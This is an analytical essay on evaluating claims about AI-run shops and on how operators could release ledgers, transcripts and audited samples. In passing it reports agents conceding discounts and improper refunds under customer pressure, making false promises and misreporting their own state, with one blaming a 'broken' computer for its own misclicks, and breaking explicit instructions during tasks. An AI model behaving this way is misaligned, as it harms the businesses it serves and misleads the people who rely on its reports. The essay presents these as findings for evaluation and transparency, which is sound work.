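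About a third of this effect came from people who said the story hadn't influenced them. The effect disappeared when the researchers replaced the stories with more neutral ones. Four points is a small shift, and people may treat news about real shops differently from news about invented companies. Still, the result is a reason to write an accurate headline instead of relying on the second paragraph to correct it.

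### Checks for a reader

1. Which figure is it? Sales, spending, the cash balance and profit can all appear in a headline as "made" or "lost". A photo that KQED published in December shows a screen in Andon Market with the amount $26,247.21, which the caption doesn't explain. If it is total sales, the shop has sold only about $1,250 more than the $25,000 reported in September. If it is the balance, nearly $36,000 of the $62,000 has gone. It also helps to know who produced the figure, since a trade site once presented a number from one of Seymour Cash's messages as the revenue of every location.

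2. Is it a percentage without a starting number? *The benefits of providing absolute rather than relative risks* describes two versions of a BBC News story about mushrooms and memory problems. In one, eating mushrooms lowered the risk by 50%. In the other, about nine in 100 people who ate a lot of mushrooms had the diagnosis, compared with 19 in 100 of those who ate few. Anthropic's 80% fall in discounts is like the first version, and readers need the second.

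3. Which period does it cover? The $1,000 loss in the newsroom was a reading from partway through the trial. The agent may also have changed since then. August articles about the dismissal describe Luna as running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, while the screen in KQED's photo names Claude Fable 5.2.

4. Which costs does it include? Schäfer's comparison of Andon Market's revenue with its model usage makes the shop look close to breaking even, but it leaves out rent, wages and stock.

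5. Who selected the story? Several articles about the same event may all depend on one post by the operator, in which case they count as one source. A reporter's own visit or interview with staff adds a second.

6. What did humans do? Words such as "recommended", "approved" and "reviewed" are often in the body of the article when the headline has "decided" or "fired". Petersson told Fortune in June that the shops have zero human "decision-makers". Two months later, people at his company prompted, reviewed and carried out the dismissal.

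## Deciding how much of the logs to release

People who doubt a headline about an AI-run shop can rarely check it, because only the operator has the records. The operator could release just some of them. The table lists five possible releases from smallest to largest, and assumes that an operator who makes one has also made the smaller ones. Readers can't answer any of the questions in the last column from Anthropic's two reports on Project Vend.

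| What the operator releases | What outsiders could newly work out | Project Vend question |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly totals of sales, costs and cash for each location | Whether the shop is growing, and whether one location's profit hides another's loss | Did the original San Francisco machine improve in phase two? |
| Item-by-item ledger of sales, refunds and purchases | Profit under any rule for counting costs | How often did Claudius sell below cost? |
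| Price and stock histories, with the date of each change to the agent | Whether results changed after a new price or a new tool | Which changes came just before the phase two recovery? |
| Random sample of conversations | How common a behaviour is | How often did Claudius give in to haggling? |
| Full transcripts with tool calls | How the agent reached a decision, and what people did about it | How many purchases did the human approver refuse? |

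### Totals and ledgers

The two shops that opened in 2026 already show running totals on screens, but a total can leave the size of a loss unclear, as at the Stockholm café. When a columnist for Nextgov/FCW visited in about June 2026, the café's screen showed a balance of 18,486 kronor, down from 300,000 kronor (about $28,000) on 15 March, which the column called a loss of 93.8%. An Associated Press story carried by Daily Sabah in early May had put the original budget at just over $21,000. *Real-World AI Agent Deployment and Long-Horizon Behavioral Evaluation* (2026), the software company ZenML's summary of a talk by Andon Labs, puts the loss at only about $6,000 for the months when Gemini ran the café.

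All three could be right. At the exchange rate PYMNTS used, $21,000 is about 200,000 kronor, so Andon Labs may have added another 100,000 kronor later or spent that much before the opening. The $6,000 equals the difference between the $9,000 of sales and the $15,000 of supplier payments that Andon Labs reported in July, so it probably leaves out rent and wages. A ledger would settle both points because it would list each payment from the owner and each month's rent separately.

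By December 2026, no AI-run shop with real customers appears to have published an item-by-item ledger. The closest thing comes from AI Digest, which runs the AI Village, a project in which AI agents with their own computers share a group chat and work towards goals set by staff. From 26 June to 16 July 2025, according to AI Digest, four of the agents competed to run the most profitable online merchandise shop. Staff announced each shop's profit and number of orders, which appear in AI Digest's *I’m Gemini. I sold T-shirts. It was weirder than I expected*. A language model also wrote a summary of the contest, AI Digest's *Create your own merch store*, and it doesn't match:

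| Agent | Profit | Orders in the final tally | Orders in the AI-written summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | $126 | 24 | 40 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | $68 | 8 | 8 |
| o3 | $39 | 8 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $22 | 4 | None, since it "never" listed a product |

Opus misread its sales dashboard and greatly overcounted its orders, and the summary probably repeats the error. Gemini mistakenly counted zero sales. A reader with every message from the contest could easily have reached the same wrong totals, so transcripts can't replace payment records.

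For Project Vend, a ledger with unit costs would let anyone count the sales made below cost. Readers can't get that count from Anthropic's chart of weekly profit, because a profitable week can still include many sales at a loss.

A ledger would also help compare the models that have run the café. Andon Labs replaced Gemini with GPT, but Gemini was in charge during the opening weeks, when press coverage brought in curious visitors, so comparing total sales favours it. According to ZenML, Gemini agreed to discounts as steep as 99%, while GPT was much harder to manipulate. With a ledger, outsiders could calculate the average price customers paid for a coffee under each model, which depends much less on the number of visitors.

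### Finding the cause of the phase two recovery

Anthropic thinks Claudius probably struggled in phase one because it lacked the right tools. If Anthropic published price and stock histories, along with the date of each change, outsiders could test whether the tools Claudius got in phase two explain the later run of profitable weeks. For example, if Claudius stopped quoting prices below cost in the week the stock system began showing it what it had paid, and Seymour Cash arrived a month later, the stock system would be a much more likely explanation than Seymour.

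AI Digest publishes a list of this kind for its agents, with dated changes to prompts, tools, memory and models. It asks researchers to read the list before drawing conclusions about how the agents' behaviour changed over time.

Dates don't help separate the effects of two changes made in the same week. Someone would have to run the shop again with only one of them. Andon Labs has an easier way to do something similar, which is to copy the state of an agent in a real business into a simulation and continue from there. It calls the copy a digital clone. After a radio station run by Gemini played a song associated with Nazi marches at a listener's request, Andon Labs used clones to put the same request to several models. According to ZenML, Grok 4.3 agreed more than 90% of the time and Gemini about half the time, while Claude Opus and GPT always refused.

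Anthropic could clone Claudius as it was before phase two and ask it for the same 100 quotes with and without showing it the cost of each item. ZenML doubts that a clone stays realistic for more than a few exchanges, so the method is better suited to testing single quotes than a month of trading.

### What 200 conversations can show

Suppose 1% of a shop's conversations contain a false promise, and the operator releases 200 conversations chosen at random. The chance that none of them contains one is 0.99²⁰⁰, or 13%, so the sample has an 87% chance of containing at least one example. The table gives the chance for other shares and sample sizes:

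| Share of conversations with the behaviour | 50 released | 200 released | 1,000 released |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 92% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 39% | 87% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 5% | 18% | 63% |

A sample of 200 is therefore good for finding ordinary faults but likely to miss rare disasters, so an operator should still publish its serious incidents separately. Readers may also overlook faults that are in the sample. A reader who notices only four in five false promises has an 80% chance of finding at least one, instead of 87%.

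The sample also gives a rough estimate of how often a problem occurs. If two of the 200 conversations contain a false promise, the estimated rate is 1%, with a 95% interval from about 0.1% to 3.6%. Mohl and colleagues calculated that about 200 transcripts are enough to estimate a rate below 10% to within five percentage points. For rates of up to 40%, the margin is about eight points. Outsiders could therefore distinguish a shop that gives in to haggling 10% of the time from one that does so 40% of the time, but they couldn't distinguish a rate of 1% from a rate of 2%.

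Haggling needs a different sample because many customers never ask for a discount. If a tenth of them do, a sample of 200 conversations will include only about 20 with a request. The operator can instead draw all 200 from the conversations that contain a request, as long as it publishes how many of those there were in total.

A report can also combine groups of conversations by weighting them, as Mohl and colleagues did with transcripts that their software had and hadn't flagged. Suppose a shop has 100 flagged conversations and 1,900 unflagged ones, and releases 50 of each. Each flagged conversation counts for two and each unflagged one for 38. Without the weights, a reader would think flagged conversations made up half of the total, when they are 5%.

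Outsiders need to know that the operator didn't pick the sample. The operator could number all the conversations, publish the total, and then draw the sample using a random number that nobody at the company controls, such as one based on the next day's lottery result.

### Who has released full transcripts

Some of the most open releases come from simulations, which have no real customers to protect. For *CEO-BENCH*, Chen, Narasimhan and Liu (2026) had 16 models run an invented software company for 500 simulated days, starting with $1 million. They published the code and put the agents' actions from every run in an online viewer.

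This openness matters because the main ranking uses the best of three runs for each model. GPT-5.6 Sol came second with $11.3 million, but went bankrupt around day 190 in its other two runs. Chen and colleagues report the bankruptcies next to the ranking and chart all three runs, and readers can use the viewer to look for what went wrong.

The results also changed a great deal between versions. The Decoder's *Only three AI models finished above starting capital* reported the earlier ones:

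| Best run | Earlier version | July 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | $47.15 million | $12.63 million |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $27.8 million | $2.40 million |
| GPT-5.5 | $21.3 million | $33,260 |
| Fixed rules, no language model | $15.76 million | $15.76 million |

All three models beat the fixed rules in the earlier version, and none did in the later one. The fixed rules scored the same in both, which suggests that the difference comes from how the agents ran and not from the simulated market. An outsider would need the transcripts and code for both versions to check this, so an operator that corrects its results should keep the old files online.

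AI Digest's *AI Village dataset* is more like a shop's log, because its agents use real websites and deal with real people. It is a nearly complete export of the project's records since April 2025, with about 123,000 chat messages, 165,000 memories that the agents wrote for themselves, and 1.14 million steps on their computers, with screenshots. The screenshots can show that an agent's account is wrong. During the merchandise contest, Gemini 2.5 Pro published an article pleading for help, saying its computer was broken, but AI Village later explained that Gemini was misclicking. Someone who read only Gemini's messages would have thought the software was faulty.

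Operators of AI-run shops have released much less. Andon Labs published anonymised excerpts from its office machines, shortened for clarity. Instead of decision logs, Andon Market published a post with examples of about five kinds of decision. At dozens of decisions a day for 13 days, Luna must have made at least 300 by then. Even a plain list of them, with a column for who approved each one, would have shown how much people decided.

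### What reanalysis has found

Researchers who reread the transcripts of AI agents' tests have found problems that the scores didn't show. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, looked at τ-Bench Airline, in which an agent handles requests from simulated airline customers and must follow company policy. Thirteen models averaged 20.8% on the strict score they used, the estimated chance of getting a task right five times out of five.

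The transcripts showed that 25 of the 50 tasks were flawed. Nine had official answers that conflicted with the policy the agent had to follow, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database or the grading. Excluding these tasks raised the average to 40.0%.

Nearly all of the increase comes from dropping tasks on which the models scored almost nothing. An average of 20.8% over 50 tasks adds up to 10.4 tasks, and 40.0% over 25 adds up to 10. We'd expect this if the flawed tasks were impossible. But Kirgis and colleagues began their search with tasks that agents almost always failed, so removing them was bound to raise the average. The new score depends on their judgement about which tasks were unfair and which were merely hard, though they did check each one by hand.

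Their other finding matters more for shops. In 13 of the remaining tasks, the simulated customer had instructions to push for an exception to the policy. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo scored roughly the same on the benchmark, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in and grant an improper credit, refund or upgrade. Two shop agents with the same profit could also differ in how easily they give in, if the one that gives in more easily happened to have politer customers.

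*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) runs many agents on the same tests and publishes all their transcripts. It used a language model to search 1,634 of the transcripts. On two of the tests, the agents' final answers broke an explicit instruction in more than 60% of the failed tasks. In about 40% of the failed tasks on three tests, the agent had run into an obstacle such as a crashing browser or a missing file. Some agents did things that would be disastrous outside a test, such as booking a flight with the wrong credit card. Tests that score only the final answer give such a mistake the same zero as declining to answer.

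The search also revealed that one agent's set-up, which the researchers had taken from the benchmark's official code, included real questions from the test. They had already finished running the agent, and they threw out its results.

### Privacy, suppliers and security

An operator could publish a ledger without names at little risk, though an unusual purchase can identify the buyer. In an office, colleagues probably know who ordered the tungsten cube. Grouping rare items under a heading such as "special orders" solves most of this problem but removes some detail.

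Staff are harder to protect. Andon Market had only two or three employees, so a published rota showing 17 late arrivals for "Employee B" would identify the dismissed worker to anyone who knows the shop. Job applicants need protection too, because the 30 or so people who applied to work at the Stockholm café never agreed to appear in a dataset. An operator should leave such records out completely and say so.

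Redaction (removing or covering sensitive details) takes work and is never perfect. *ACT-2.5B* describes a collection of real sessions with coding agents. The collection's makers withheld 17 of the 200 sessions they screened for a preview, 15 after reviewing the images in them and two after a scan for identifying details. An operator that searches only the text of its log would probably miss most of what it needs to hide.

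Withholding conversations also makes estimates from a random sample less precise. If an operator withholds 17 of 200 sampled conversations and two of the other 183 show a behaviour, the number in the full sample could be anywhere from two to 19, or 1% to 9.5%. The operator can remove this uncertainty by having somebody read the withheld conversations and publishing only the number that show the behaviour.

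Suppliers may forbid a shop to publish what it pays them. The shop could then mark each sale in the ledger as above or below cost without giving the cost, although readers could still work out some costs roughly. If a drink is marked above cost at $2.50 and below cost at $2.00, the shop paid between $2.00 and $2.50 for it. Monthly totals for each product category would hide supplier prices better, but outsiders could no longer check individual sales.

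Logs can also contain passwords and other credentials. AI Digest replaces the ones it finds with a marker, warns that it may have missed some, and asks researchers to report any they come across. It leaves out the raw records of what went into each model, including the exact prompts, but may share them with vetted researchers. If someone tricks a shop's AI, readers can learn from the transcript how to repeat the trick. The operator could hold back such transcripts until it has fixed the weakness, and give a release date so that the delay doesn't become permanent.

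### Access and outside audits

Some records are too sensitive to publish but too important for only the operator to see. Kirgis and colleagues recommend combining anonymised transcripts with restricted access for independent evaluators. AI Digest already restricts access to its dataset and reviews each request by hand. Researchers must describe their plans, agree not to identify anyone and not to train AI systems on the data without permission, and tell AI Digest about anything they publish.

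An outside audit goes further, because the auditor sees the unredacted records and publishes only the answers. For an AI-run shop, the auditor could:

- match the ledger to bank statements and supplier invoices
- count the sales below cost without revealing the costs
- draw the random sample and read the conversations that the operator withheld
- compare the published episodes with the full transcripts, to check that the cuts didn't change the story

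Andon Labs and Anthropic are partners, so neither could convincingly audit the other. A bookkeeper and a researcher could probably audit a small office shop in a few days, since the operator would already have the records in order.

### Long logs and outsiders' anecdotes

Releasing all the logs doesn't mean anyone will read them. At ten seconds a step, reading the 1.14 million computer steps in the AI Village dataset would take more than 3,000 hours, or about a year and a half of full-time work. AI Digest makes the data easier to read by providing a single file of all the chat and a guide to every table. It also includes daily summaries written by a language model, but warns that they contain inaccuracies because the model wasn't given the contents of the computer sessions.

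Outsiders also need to know how the shop works. Mohl and colleagues used software to find faults in tests, and in one test it flagged missing packages as a problem even though installing them was part of the task. Readers of Claudius's phase one emails could make the same kind of mistake if they didn't know that Andon Labs staff were playing the wholesaler. So a release should include the agent's instructions and a page on who did what.

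A long log also makes it easy to find support for almost any claim. Critics can collect the ten worst conversations, and an operator the ten best. Simple counts can also mislead. A short example script included with AI Digest's dataset shows that the Claude agents have used the word "genuinely" 2.3 times as often as all the other agents combined. This may be a habit of Claude models, or there may just be more Claude agents, or they may write more. A fair comparison would use the number of uses per 1,000 words.

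The operator shouldn't try to prevent unflattering anecdotes, since some of them will be true and important. It can make them easier to judge by publishing the random sample, so anyone can check whether a strange conversation is typical. It can also ask researchers who want the full transcripts to write an analysis plan first, stating which behaviour they will count and in which conversations.

Researchers who want to explore freely can work on half of the log and test what they find on the other half. Comparing many behaviours easily turns up differences that are due only to luck, but each of these has only about a 5% chance of passing the same test on the other half. The operator should assign whole weeks to the two halves at random, because neighbouring conversations often concern the same order. It should also publish the list of approved plans, so that readers can see which never led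 to a published result.
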